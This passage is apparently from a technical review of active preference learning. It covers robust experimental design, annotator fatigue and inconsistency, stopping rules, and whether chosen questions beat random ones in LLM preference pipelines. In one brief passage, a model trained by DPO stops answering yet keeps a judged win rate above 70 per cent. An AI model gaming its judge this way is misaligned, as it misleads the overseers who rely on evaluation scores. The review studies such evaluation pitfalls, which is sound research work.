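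Ordinary active selection can also do well with a wrong model. In one test in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), the system fitted a straight line to measurements with more extreme errors than its model allowed. Ordinary active selection gave an average error of 0.26, compared with 0.68 for random selection. The model was wrong about the size of the measurement errors but correctly assumed a straight line, so the best-fitting line was the true one wherever the system measured.

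This suggests testing whether different questions lead to different best-fitting weights, rather than whether the model is wrong, which it nearly always is. If the weights do differ, the choice of questions affects what the robot learns, for better or worse, as well as how fast it learns. Otherwise, it affects only the speed. In the coin-flip example, a robot that draws its questions at random from a pool with differences of 3 learns a weight of 0.97, whereas one that constructs informative questions learns 1.47.

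### Repairs and their costs

Learning β from the answers restores the correct ratio of the weights in the unit-ball example. It takes little extra work, since it is equivalent to letting the weights grow. But it doesn't help with the coin flips, because the learned weight of 0.97 is already an estimate of βw.

A richer choice model can account for the coin flips by also learning the share of random answers. Questions with a difference of 3 are not enough on their own, since a weight of 0.97 with no coin flips predicts the same answers as a weight of 2 with 10 per cent coin flips. With 1,000 answers, half of them to questions with a difference of 0.5, the robot recovers a weight of about 2 with a standard error of 0.24. The plain Boltzmann model gives 1.07 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The richer model would need about 12 times as many answers to be as precise as the plain one appears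 to be.

Similar additions can help with other errors. Myers and colleagues handle mixed groups by learning separate weights for each type of person. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) replaces the linear reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that can represent curved relationships. In simulation, the linear model's predictions stopped improving before reaching 90 per cent accuracy, while those of the Gaussian process kept improving. But a more flexible reward doesn't help with features the robot never measures.

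Robust information gain keeps the model but trusts it less. Abdulsamad and colleagues choose questions for the worst case among all the ways a person might differ from the model by a limited amount. In their method, Bayes' rule becomes

new belief ∝ old belief × P(answer | w)ᵗ

where t is between 0 and 1, and smaller values mean less trust. They tested it on an experiment that compares two success rates using results more variable than the model assumed. The average error fell from 0.106 with ordinary information gain (t = 1) to 0.071 with t = 0.15. With t = 0.011, it rose to 0.120. The designer has to choose t before seeing any data, and the best value depends on how wrong the model is.

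*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) tests a related method on preferences. A simulated person chose between pairs of baskets of goods, and with t = 0.6 the error stayed low after ten questions whether or not the model was right. The versions that did best on the paper's other tasks couldn't be used here because they need continuous answers. On the drug problem, the robust methods learned more slowly than ordinary information gain when the model was right. With t = 0.2 and a wrong model, the version that can handle choices got worse with more data.

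Trusting the answers less, by raising every probability to the power t, makes the belief narrow more slowly but doesn't change where it settles for a given set of questions. The final estimate can improve only if different questions are chosen. In the coin-flip example with differences of 3, t = 0.1 increases the standard deviation after 1,000 answers from 0.05 to 0.15, but the robot still learns a weight of 0.97, and the true weight is still seven standard deviations away.

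Sloman and colleagues found that assuming noisier answers than the model otherwise would reduced the disadvantage of active selection. In their experiments with curves, the benefit was almost the same when they kept the original questions, so it came from less confident predictions. Assuming more noise makes the robot less overconfident but doesn't necessarily make its estimates more accurate. For a linear reward with unrestricted weights, assuming a lower β would mostly make the learned weights larger.

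They also suggest adding exploratory questions, but a few of these may not change the estimate much. In the coin-flip example, making 20 per cent of the questions differ by 0.5 moves the learned weight only from 0.97 to 0.99, because the easy questions still dominate the fit. The robot can correct for this by weighting each answer by how common such questions will be in use. If it will face only differences of 0.5, it then learns a weight of 1.77, but it has wasted 80 per cent of its questions.

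*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) takes this idea further by fixing the target in advance. It defines each language model's score by the closest Bradley–Terry fit to people's choices when every pair counts equally, regardless of which pairs people compared. This definition makes sense even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. But the system has to estimate the choice probabilities for every pair without relying on that model, which takes more data or a more flexible predictor.

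Random questions may be more useful as a check than as training data. The robot can set some answers aside and compare them with its predictions, but the questions have to differ from those it learned from. After learning a weight of 0.97 from differences of 3, it predicts new answers of that kind perfectly. For differences of 0.5, it predicts that the person will be right 62 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 71. That gap would reach twice its standard error after about 100 answers, which is more than many people would give in a session.

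Checks that use questions with obvious answers can need fewer questions. A robot that has learned 1.77 from differences of 0.5 predicts that only 0.5 per cent of answers will be wrong when the difference is 3, but 5.2 per cent actually are. In 50 such questions, it would predict about a one-in-four chance of seeing any mistakes, but would typically see two or three. A robot that selects questions by information gain would rarely ask these, because its model predicts that it would learn almost nothing from the answers.

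## Fatigue, changing answers and the cost of a question

Someone who gets every obvious question right at the start of a session may start missing them an hour later. The choice models so far leave this out, because in them an answer depends only on the question and the reward weights. A tired person breaks three assumptions behind the greedy guarantees:

- **Answers are independent given the reward.** Bıyık and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their journal version. With a 10 per cent error rate, each matching answer to a repeated question multiplies the odds by nine. But if the person was bored and just pressed the same button again, only the first answer is evidence.
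- **A question is worth the same wherever it comes in the order.** An answer to an ideal two-way question carries 0.53 bits at a 10 per cent error rate and 0.12 at 30 per cent, so a robot would need four or five tired answers to replace one fresh answer.
- **Each question has a known cost.** Choosing questions by gain per unit of cost, as Golovin and Krause do, requires knowing the costs. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, so the same work cost one person almost four times as much as another.

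### When the order matters

Suppose a robot asks a person two questions about unrelated preferences. The robot has no idea which option the person prefers in question A, and is already 90 per cent sure of the preference in question B. The person errs 10 per cent of the time on whichever question comes first and 30 per cent of the time on the second.

| Order | First answer (bits) | Second answer (bits) | Total (bits) |
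| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| B, then A | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Ordinary submodularity is a property of functions that give each set one value. Here the value of the same two questions depends on their order, so the definition doesn't apply.

This alone doesn't break greedy selection, which would correctly ask A first. Suppose that, at each step, fatigue multiplied every question's gain by the same factor, and that this factor fell as more questions were asked. The 63 per cent guarantee would still hold for any f that satisfied it without fatigue, because the discounted total is a weighted sum of what the robot has achieved after one question, after two, and so on, and the guarantee applies to each term.

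Fatigue is a more serious problem for greedy selection when some questions are more tiring than others. Suppose the robot can ask about many unrelated preferences, each equally likely to go either way. Most questions show a pair of short clips, which people judge with a 10 per cent error rate. One question shows a pair of long clips, which people judge with an 8 per cent error rate, but watching them raises the error rate on every later question to 30 per cent. Greedy selection starts with the long clips because they provide 0.60 bits rather than 0.53, and it collects 1.67 bits from ten questions. Leaving the long clips until last would collect 5.38 bits, so greedy selection gets 31 per cent of the optimum. If the long clips made the person answer every later question at random, it would get only 11 per cent.

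Some theory allows for the order of choices. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) analyses greedy selection by calculating how much a system loses if it keeps its greedy choices so far and copies the best plan from then on. With the clips, that loss is 3.7 bits after the first question, which gained only 0.6 bits, far too little to cover the loss.

Mitrovic, Kazemi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sequence Submodularity*, combine order with feedback. Their running example is a system that recommends films. An arrow from *The Fellowship of the Ring* to *The Two Towers* stands for the extra value of seeing them in that order, and a loop on each film stands for its value in any order. A sequence collects the loops of its films and every arrow that it follows in the right direction. The value of an arrow can depend on whether the viewer liked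 the films. If the value of the collected arrows and loops is adaptive monotone, and satisfies a relaxed form of adaptive submodularity with parameter γ, their greedy method achieves at least

γ / (2d + γ)

of what the best policy achieves, where d is the largest number of arrows pointing at any one item.

Fatigue doesn't fit this framework, which requires that collecting more arrows never reduces the expected value. Asking only A collects A's loop and is worth 0.53 bits. Asking B and then A collects the same loop, B's loop and the arrow from B to A, but is worth only 0.33 bits. Like Golovin and Krause's set-up, the framework also fixes every answer in advance, but a tired person might have answered differently if asked earlier.

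It fits warm-up effects better, where an early question makes later ones more valuable. Even then, if each of 20 questions could help all the others, the guarantee would be under 3 per cent. Mitrovic and colleagues show that a guarantee that did not depend on the structure of the arrows at all would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard some problems are to solve.

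### How tired people get in choice surveys

Survey researchers have studied fatigue for decades, using data much like answers to preference queries. Respondents make a series of choices between options with several attributes, such as routes with different travel times and tolls. The researchers estimate a *scale* parameter, which plays the same role as β and falls when choices become more random.

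The usual reference for fatigue is a 1994 paper by Bradley and Daly, who found that scale fell significantly over a survey of up to 16 two-way choices. But Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, analysed five datasets with 8 to 16 choices per person and found no clear downward trend in any of them. In one sample from a toll-road survey in Atlanta, scale rose, especially after the fourth choice. Among Danish travellers who weren't commuting, scale dropped sharply after the first choice, but this was because so many had picked the left-hand option at first, which made their choices easy to predict.

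Letting scale vary barely changed the estimated trade-offs between time and money, but the relative weights did change in some surveys. In a rail study, 397 people made 15 choices each and became more sensitive to time, cost and safety as they went along, but by different amounts. Hess and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been learning their own preferences. For a robot, this could be worse than fatigue, because changing the ratios between learned weights can reverse a preference, while fatigue mostly rescales the weights.

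Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, found a small fatigue effect. They asked 624 people to make 16 choices about conserving rare fish in an Irish lake. Scale was 0.122 lower for the last four choices than for the ninth to twelfth, where it was set to 1. For a two-way question with a 10 per cent error rate, a fall of that size would raise the error rate to about 13 per cent and cut the information from 0.53 to 0.45 bits. Scale would have to fall by 0.61 for the error rate to reach 30 per cent.

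Respondents also differed from the average. When Campbell and colleagues allowed for several types of respondent, they estimated that about two-thirds had stable preferences and stable scale throughout. The rest were split about equally between people whose preferences changed and people whose scale changed. But they chose the boundaries between the early, middle and late phases that best fitted the data, which tends to exaggerate the differences between phases. For the people whose scale changed, the estimate for the last phase was also too imprecise to show whether it rose or fell.

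Other surveys give a similarly mixed picture:

- In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, errors increased towards the end.
- In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns. Their dislike of losing whole weekends off grew, while their preferences about night work and pay stayed fairly stable.
- Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) describes three studies with 32 choices each, which found that fatigue was real but had limited practical importance.
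- *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, cites some evidence that errors and drop-outs increase as surveys approach 20 choices, but also notes that the first few answers can be unusually noisy.

For sessions of up to about 20 questions, assuming that errors rise from 10 to 30 per cent looks much too pessimistic. This is less certain for sessions of 150 questions, like those Bıyık and Sadigh ran. Hess and colleagues cite one experiment with 96 choices, in which scale rose up to a point and then fell.

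Fatigue is harder to measure when a robot chooses the questions. Hess and colleagues used only surveys with randomised question order, so late questions were no harder on average than early ones. A robot that maximises information gain under the Boltzmann model tends to ask about options that are closer in value as its belief narrows, so even a person who wasn't tired would make more mistakes late in the session. To separate fatigue from difficulty, the robot could repeat some questions or insert questions for comparison at random times.

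### When people judge language models

People who compare chatbot answers often change their minds, even when they aren't tired. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers and then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer as before 68 per cent of the time.

The rate at which a person's two judgements of the same comparison agree gives a rough estimate of their error rate. If the person errs with the same probability e each time, independently, the two judgements agree with probability (1 − e)² + e².

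| Strength of the original preference | Same answer preferred again | Implied error rate | Bits per ideal question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much better | 74% | 15% | 0.38 |
| Slightly better | 59% | 29% | 0.13 |
| All | 68% | 20% | 0.28 |

The slight preferences are about as unreliable as those of the imaginary tired person. The sample is small, though, and the implied error rates are somewhat too high because a switch to "about the same" counts as a disagreement. The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

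Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some inconsistent answers don't express a preference. A person who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, which a model such as the Boltzmann model can represent. But someone with no opinion may pick an answer to be cooperative, and someone else may react to the wording or order of the options. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of that change may have come from losing those annotators' real opinions along with their noise.

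There is little direct evidence about fatigue in this kind of work. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when people chose between two answers and by 0.03 an hour with the labelling method it proposes, but each method had only five annotators. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) found signs of fatigue after an hour.

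Studies of other labelling tasks suggest that people vary a lot. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), two of three annotators gave longer and longer runs of identical labels, and agreement fell fastest in the same batches. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) hid 80 repeated items among the text that two annotators labelled, and they kept their original labels for 61 and 67 of them. One annotator used the label "annoying" more often in the second batch, but at a steady rate within each batch. The batches were labelled on different days, so the shift probably wasn't due to fatigue within a session. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but this is a more forgiving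 test than asking whether someone still prefers the same answer.

### When to stop asking

If questions take effort, the robot should at some point leave the person alone. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q) from the information gain of each question Q and choose the question with the largest

information gain of Q − c(Q)

The cost of a question can include the time it takes, how hard it is to interpret, or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The theorem shows that the robot should stop asking if and only if the best available value is negative.

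Subtracting a question's cost from its information gain can rank questions differently from dividing the gain by the cost, as Golovin and Krause do. Suppose one question gains 0.5 bits in 45 seconds and another gains 0.2 bits in 10 seconds. Golovin and Krause's rule favors the second because it gains more bits per second. But if the designer values each second of the person's time at 0.005 bits, subtraction favors the first, which has a net value of 0.275 bits, compared with 0.15 for the second. Subtraction requires the designer to decide how many bits a person's time is worth.

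The stopping theorem fails on the earlier example of one repeatable question, whose gain rises from 0.21 bits to 0.53 after a surprising answer. If the question costs 0.25, its net value is negative at first and the theorem tells the robot to stop. But the robot could ask once, and ask again only if the answer is surprising:

| Question | Chance of asking | Gain (bits) | Cost (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
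| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100% | 0.211 | 0.25 | −0.039 |
| Follow-up | 18% | 0.531 | 0.25 | +0.051 |
| Total | | | | +0.012 |

Continuing is therefore worthwhile. The theorem's assumptions allow this case, since the answers are independent given the weights, the cost is constant and the choice model is correct. The case doesn't depend on repeating a question, because two different questions with the same reward margins would work equally well.

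The gap is in the proof in the appendix. Bıyık and colleagues consider a plan with k + 1 questions and write its value as the total information minus the total cost of all k + 1. On average over the answers, earlier questions can only reduce what a later one adds, so the total is at most k + 1 times the best net value available now, which is negative. This argument is correct for a robot that commits to its questions in advance. In the example, always asking twice would gain 0.33 bits and cost 0.50, a loss of 0.17. The better plan usually stops after one question, which lowers its expected cost to 0.295 bits, and it still gains 0.307. The proof leaves out plans in which the robot decides whether to continue after hearing an answer, although the robot does this after every question.

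Adaptive submodularity would close the gap if costs never fell, because no question's gain could rise, so a question that wasn't worth asking now would never become worth asking. The journal version repeats the theorem and its proof, even though it also says that information gain is not adaptive submodular.

The loss in the example is tiny, but it can be much larger. Suppose the robot's model gives a 99 per cent probability that someone has standard tastes. If they don't, each of 100 separate yes-or-no preferences is equally likely to go either way. An error-free question about whether their tastes are standard gains 0.08 bits. If every question has a cost of 0.1 bits, the stopping rule ends the session at once. That first question alone would lose 0.02 bits on average, but it has a 1 per cent chance of leading to 100 questions with a net value of 0.9 bits each. Stopping therefore loses about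 0.88 bits on average.

The rule can also fail when costs change. In the journal version, costs depend only on the question, but a cost based on how many similar questions the person has seen depends on the history. The proof still holds if the cost rises with fatigue, but not if it falls after a rest. If the question that gains 0.21 bits costs 0.25 tonight and 0.15 tomorrow morning, the robot should pause instead of stopping for good.

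In simulations, the rule stopped close to the point where the total gain minus cost was highest. Bıyık and colleagues first used 100 simulated people to set the cost so that the rule would stop when accuracy levelled off, then tested the rule on 100 others. This is reasonable evidence that the rule works with a well-chosen cost, but it doesn't help a designer decide what cost to assign to a real person's time.

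### What systems do instead

The simplest precaution is to make questions easier, and choosing them by information gain already helped do this in the robot user study. Bıyık and colleagues also tried a cost that favours questions where one feature differs much more than the others, since people may find these easier to interpret.

Another option is to let people answer "about equal". Write d for the reward of A minus the reward of B, and δ for the smallest difference the person notices. The choice model of Bıyık and colleagues is then

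P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d))  
P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d))  
P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With δ = 0, this is the ordinary Boltzmann model. At a margin of ln 9, people who have to choose pick the worse option 10 per cent of the time. With δ = 1, they pick it only 4 per cent of the time and say "about equal" 19 per cent of the time. If two equally likely candidates favour opposite options by this margin, the information from an answer rises from 0.53 to 0.58 bits, because people no longer have to guess when they can't tell. In simulations, the extra option still helped when the robot had to learn δ.

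*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates a system that assigns labelling work according to people's mood and fatigue, with fatigue rising once they pass certain numbers of labels. A real system would have to learn these thresholds for each person, which would also require answers from them.

Timing is easy to record but can be hard to interpret. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* tracked how long each of 60 comparisons took and kept the data from an unusually fast annotator, partly because their pace stayed steady. A steady pace suggests the annotator didn't start rushing, but someone can also be careless throughout. Unannounced repeat questions and questions with obvious answers test reliability more directly, but they use up some of the annotator's patience.

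Most projects rely on simpler measures. *SIPO* (2025) had people make 200 comparisons in random order and let them take breaks at any time. Random order spreads the effects of fatigue evenly over the items, but a robot that chooses each question based on previous answers can't fully randomise the order. It can still start with a few practice questions and limit the session to perhaps 20 questions or an hour. Fixing the number of questions also avoids the stopping problem and restores the setting of the fixed-budget guarantee, as long as the person stays reliable until the end and the robot's measure of progress is adaptive submodular.

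## Whether chosen questions beat random ones in practice

When no guarantee applies, the obvious test of greedy selection is whether it learns faster than random selection, and nearly all experiments use this test. The theorem instead compares greedy selection with the best adaptive plan, and a system can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

In the eight-candidate problem with the all-three-features question, two greedy questions removed 11/16 of the prior mass on average, compared with 12/16 under the best plan. Of the six possible pairs of different questions, three leave out the all-three-features question and match the best plan, and the other three match greedy selection. A random pair therefore removes 11.5/16 on average, which beats greedy selection even though greedy selection is close to optimal. Greedy selection can also match the best plan and still do no better than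 random, as happens when all the questions in a pool are equally useful.

### Measuring uncertainty in a neural network

A belief over five reward weights is manageable, but a neural reward model can have billions of weights. Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call uncertainty estimation for such models a key challenge.

The most common shortcut is to train an ensemble of networks from different starting points and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. To save computation, the ensemble members can share one large network and differ only in a small final part. A Bayesian last layer also fixes the large network, but keeps a probability distribution over the final layer's weights. Zhou and Bıyık instead run a short warm-up and find the few directions in which training moved the network's weights most. They then keep a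 bell-shaped probability distribution along only those directions and update it after each answer. The system can draw as many reward models from this distribution as it needs to estimate information gain.

Thompson sampling chooses a question without scoring every candidate. The system draws a reward function at random from its belief and picks the response that function ranks highest, then draws another function to pick the second response.

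Most systems choose questions in batches. Finding the best batch would mean searching over every combination of possible answers, so Bıyık and colleagues instead use a determinantal point process, which rewards a batch for being both informative and varied. For two questions with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, its usual form is

batch score = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Two questions that each score 1 but have a similarity of 0.95 get a batch score of 0.10. Replacing one of them with a question that scores 0.6 but has a similarity of 0.2 to the remaining question raises the batch score to 0.35.

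### A pipeline for language-model data

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a pipeline that produces preference data for training language models. It works through about 60,000 prompts in batches of 64:

1. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt.
2. A fixed reward model turns each response into a list of features, and 20 small networks turn the features into rewards. The mean of these is the predicted reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.
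3. The system gives each response a range of plausible rewards, one or two standard deviations either side of the mean.
4. It selects two of the 30 responses for comparison. In one method, it draws a random value from each response's range and takes the response with the highest value. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest.
5. A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, rates both responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The one with the higher average wins.
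6. The system retrains the 20 small networks on the answers so far. A penalty holds each one near its random starting point, because they would otherwise converge and stop disagreeing.

The system uses every prompt, so it chooses only among the 435 possible pairs of responses to each one. The method in step 4 favours pairs with a large gap in quality, where the system can usually predict the answer. Selecting by information gain would tend to avoid such pairs.

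Melikidze and colleagues used the finished datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, by direct preference optimization (DPO). They also trained separate reward models and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the system picks two responses | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model | Judge's mean score, winner and loser |
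| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.5 and 3.6 |
| Most uncertain choice probability | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.7 and 3.2 |
| Two likely winners (Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.9 and 4.6 |
| Likely best and likely worst (step 4) | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.8 and 2.0 |
| Largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.7 and 2.1 |
| Always a 32-billion and a 0.6-billion model | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.5 and 2.9 |

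The two large-gap methods produced better language models with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random selection did with 60,000. One chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, accounts for much of the average improvement, but without it the method in step 4 still improved scores by 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random selection.

However, this doesn't show that asking informative questions pays off. The method that looked for the most uncertain choices did worse than random on the language-model benchmarks. The best result there came from always pairing the same two models and assuming that the larger one's response was better, which takes no labels at all. DPO seems to learn more from clear contrasts, wherever they come from. (The fixed pair did much worse with two other training methods, as well as for reward models.)

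The advantage for reward models is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the two large-gap methods with five random seeds, the average improvements were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the table's 0.278 for random selection. The repeats may have used settings tuned for the language-model benchmarks. The pipeline reduces only the number of labels needed, since each prompt still requires 30 responses.

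### A tenfold saving and a null result

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report an even larger saving. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The system then asked about the pair whose predicted choice probability varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks. This is close to maximising information gain. If p is the average prediction and the networks roughly agree,

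information gain ≈ variance of the predictions / (2 ln 2 × p(1 − p))

For the earlier pair of candidates, which favour opposite routes by one unit of reward, this approximation gives 0.15 bits, and the exact value is 0.16.

This system used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a model trained offline on 200,000 labels. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained on real human feedback.

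The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, not to random questions. The offline system collected all its responses from the starting model, while the new one kept improving the model that wrote them. The right control is another version Asghari and colleagues ran, which also kept improving the model but picked two of its 16 responses at random to compare. It also did much better than offline training, so part of the saving came from updating the model. The projected thousandfold saving at a million labels also uses offline training as its baseline.

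Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used DPO to train four models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on the models' own responses. Each run used 10,000 examples from one of three tasks, labeled by reward models or versions of GPT-5. The active method first picked the prompts where the model's responses were most unpredictable, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model.

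The results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model, most with three random seeds per method. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of them. Many of the differences were small, but some were larger. With GPT-5 as the judge on general instructions, the model trained on random pairs won 54.7 per cent of comparisons, while the one trained on chosen pairs won 49.0 per cent, slightly worse than the starting model. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection.

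Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse. On one harmlessness task, a small Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks with random selection and nothing with active selection. But on the instruction task with a weak judge, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained slightly with random selection.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *ActiveDPO* reports that an earlier active method did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama 2. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trains models to check each step of a piece of reasoning, and compares 256,000 chosen items with 256,000 random ones from a pool of over a million. The chosen items led to significantly better error detection, but they were not preference queries.

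Evidence from real people is scarce. In Zhou and Bıyık's simulated control tasks, their method learned at least as efficiently as four other ways of estimating uncertainty. But with crowd-sourced human labels, none of the methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones. The clearest saving with people is still the 10 to 35 per cent that Myers and colleagues found.

### Why the results differ

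Both Melikidze and Oh's groups tested methods that favour large gaps, but they measured the gaps differently. In DPO, the size of the update from a pair is proportional to

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

where m is the margin by which the model in training already favours the winning response. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 units has less than a tenth of the effect of a tie. Oh and colleagues chose pairs with large margins according to the model in training, so it had little to learn from them unless it was confidently wrong. At the very start, every margin is zero and can't guide the choice. Melikidze and colleagues took their gaps from a separate reward model, so the model in training hadn't learned them yet.

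Their pool was also much more varied. When they restricted it to the 15 largest models, performance fell substantially, but a pool of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as all 30 models. Oh and colleagues' responses all came from one model, which leaves less to choose between. They suspect the model's own responses were informative enough for random selection to work well.

Researchers also sometimes use "active selection" to mean different methods, so a null result for one is weak evidence about another. The method Oh and colleagues tested, from a 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues, picks the pairs with the largest margins. *CoAct* (2026) attributes a nearly opposite method to the same paper, one that picks the pairs where the model is least certain.

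Batch size matters less for these language-model systems than for robots, because a batch of 64 different prompts with one pair each is unlikely to contain many near-duplicates.

Bad uncertainty estimates can make the system skip useful questions. Suppose two answers to a maths problem differ in a single digit, and the fixed network gives them almost identical features. All the small networks then assign nearly the same reward to both, so the system detects no disagreement and doesn't ask, although a person could easily say which is right. Adding more small networks wouldn't help, because they all use the same features. Bad estimates can also lead the system to select text that isn't worth learning from. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, the method designed to pick the most uncertain choices mostly selected responses of erratic quality from small, older models.

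Simulated judges may also make active selection look better than it is. Asghari and colleagues' simulator turns rewards into choices with the same Boltzmann formula that the learner assumes, and Sloman and colleagues' experiments with gambles showed that such a match can make a great difference. The simulator's rewards come from a much larger model, so the learner can't reproduce them exactly, but fatigue and the order of the options don't affect the simulated choices.

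### Different measures, different winners

*Do We Use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2022) reviewed the measures robotics researchers use to test reward learning on simulated people. Most belong to one of two classes, and both can fail to show how good the learned behaviour is.

Such failures are easy to construct. Suppose the true weights are (0.72, 0.69), the robot has learned (0.69, 0.72), and it can take one of two routes with features (50, −50) and (−50, 50). The cosine between the true and learned weights is 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. But the true rewards of the routes are 1.5 and −1.5, and the robot picks the second. Measuring the reward of the learned behaviour as a share of the best possible reward can make poor choices look good when all feasible routes have similar rewards. If the rewards range from 98 to 100, a robot that always takes the worst route scores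 98 per cent.

Language-model studies have similar problems, especially when the same judge provides the labels and scores the result. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a model gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its judged win rate was above 70 per cent.

Results can also look very different as a saving in labels and as a gain in performance. Asghari and colleagues fit their win rates with the formula

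win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. If b were 0.1, ten times as many labels would raise the win rate from 60 to 68 per cent. A tenfold saving and a gain of eight points would then be the same result. Small errors matter more when researchers report savings. An error of just two points, from 60 to 62 per cent, would look like a 40 per cent saving in labels.

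### An experiment for each comparison

A convincing comparison of chosen and random questions would use real people and a single pool of responses. One group would answer random questions, and another would answer questions chosen by information gain. A third set of pairs would be labelled by a fixed rule that always prefers the larger model's response, to check whether human labels are needed at all. Everything else would be the same, including the batch size and how often the system retrains. Other people would answer a random set of test questions. If two reward models disagree on 10 per cent of these, about 2,000 test questions give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. The whole experiment would need repeating several times, because a single training run can do well by chance.

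They could then fit a reward model to the people's answers and rerun the experiment with simulated people who follow the Boltzmann model. If choosing questions saved many labels in the simulation but few with real people, the most likely explanation would be that the Boltzmann model describes real people's answers poorly.

Researchers can compare greedy selection with the best adaptive plan without human participants, because both depend only on the robot's model. But the best plan is hard to compute. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library for robot preference learning, notes that planning a full sequence of questions is NP-hard.

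For a tiny problem, though, a computer can find the best plan exactly. Suppose there are 20 two-way questions, a few hundred candidate weights and a budget of six questions. The order of the answers doesn't affect the final belief, so there are 38,760 sets of questions and 64 sets of answers to each, or about 2.5 million outcomes. The computer can score each outcome by how good a route the robot would choose, then work backwards to find the best question at every step. Repeating this for thousands of random problems with different values of β would measure how far greedy selection typically falls short of the best plan, and when it falls furthest short.

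Computing the best plan exactly is impractical for large pools of questions. With a pool of 500,000, asking just three questions allows about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ combinations of questions and answers. At that size, researchers can only compare greedy selection with an upper limit on what any plan could achieve, such as 1 bit of information per two-way question.
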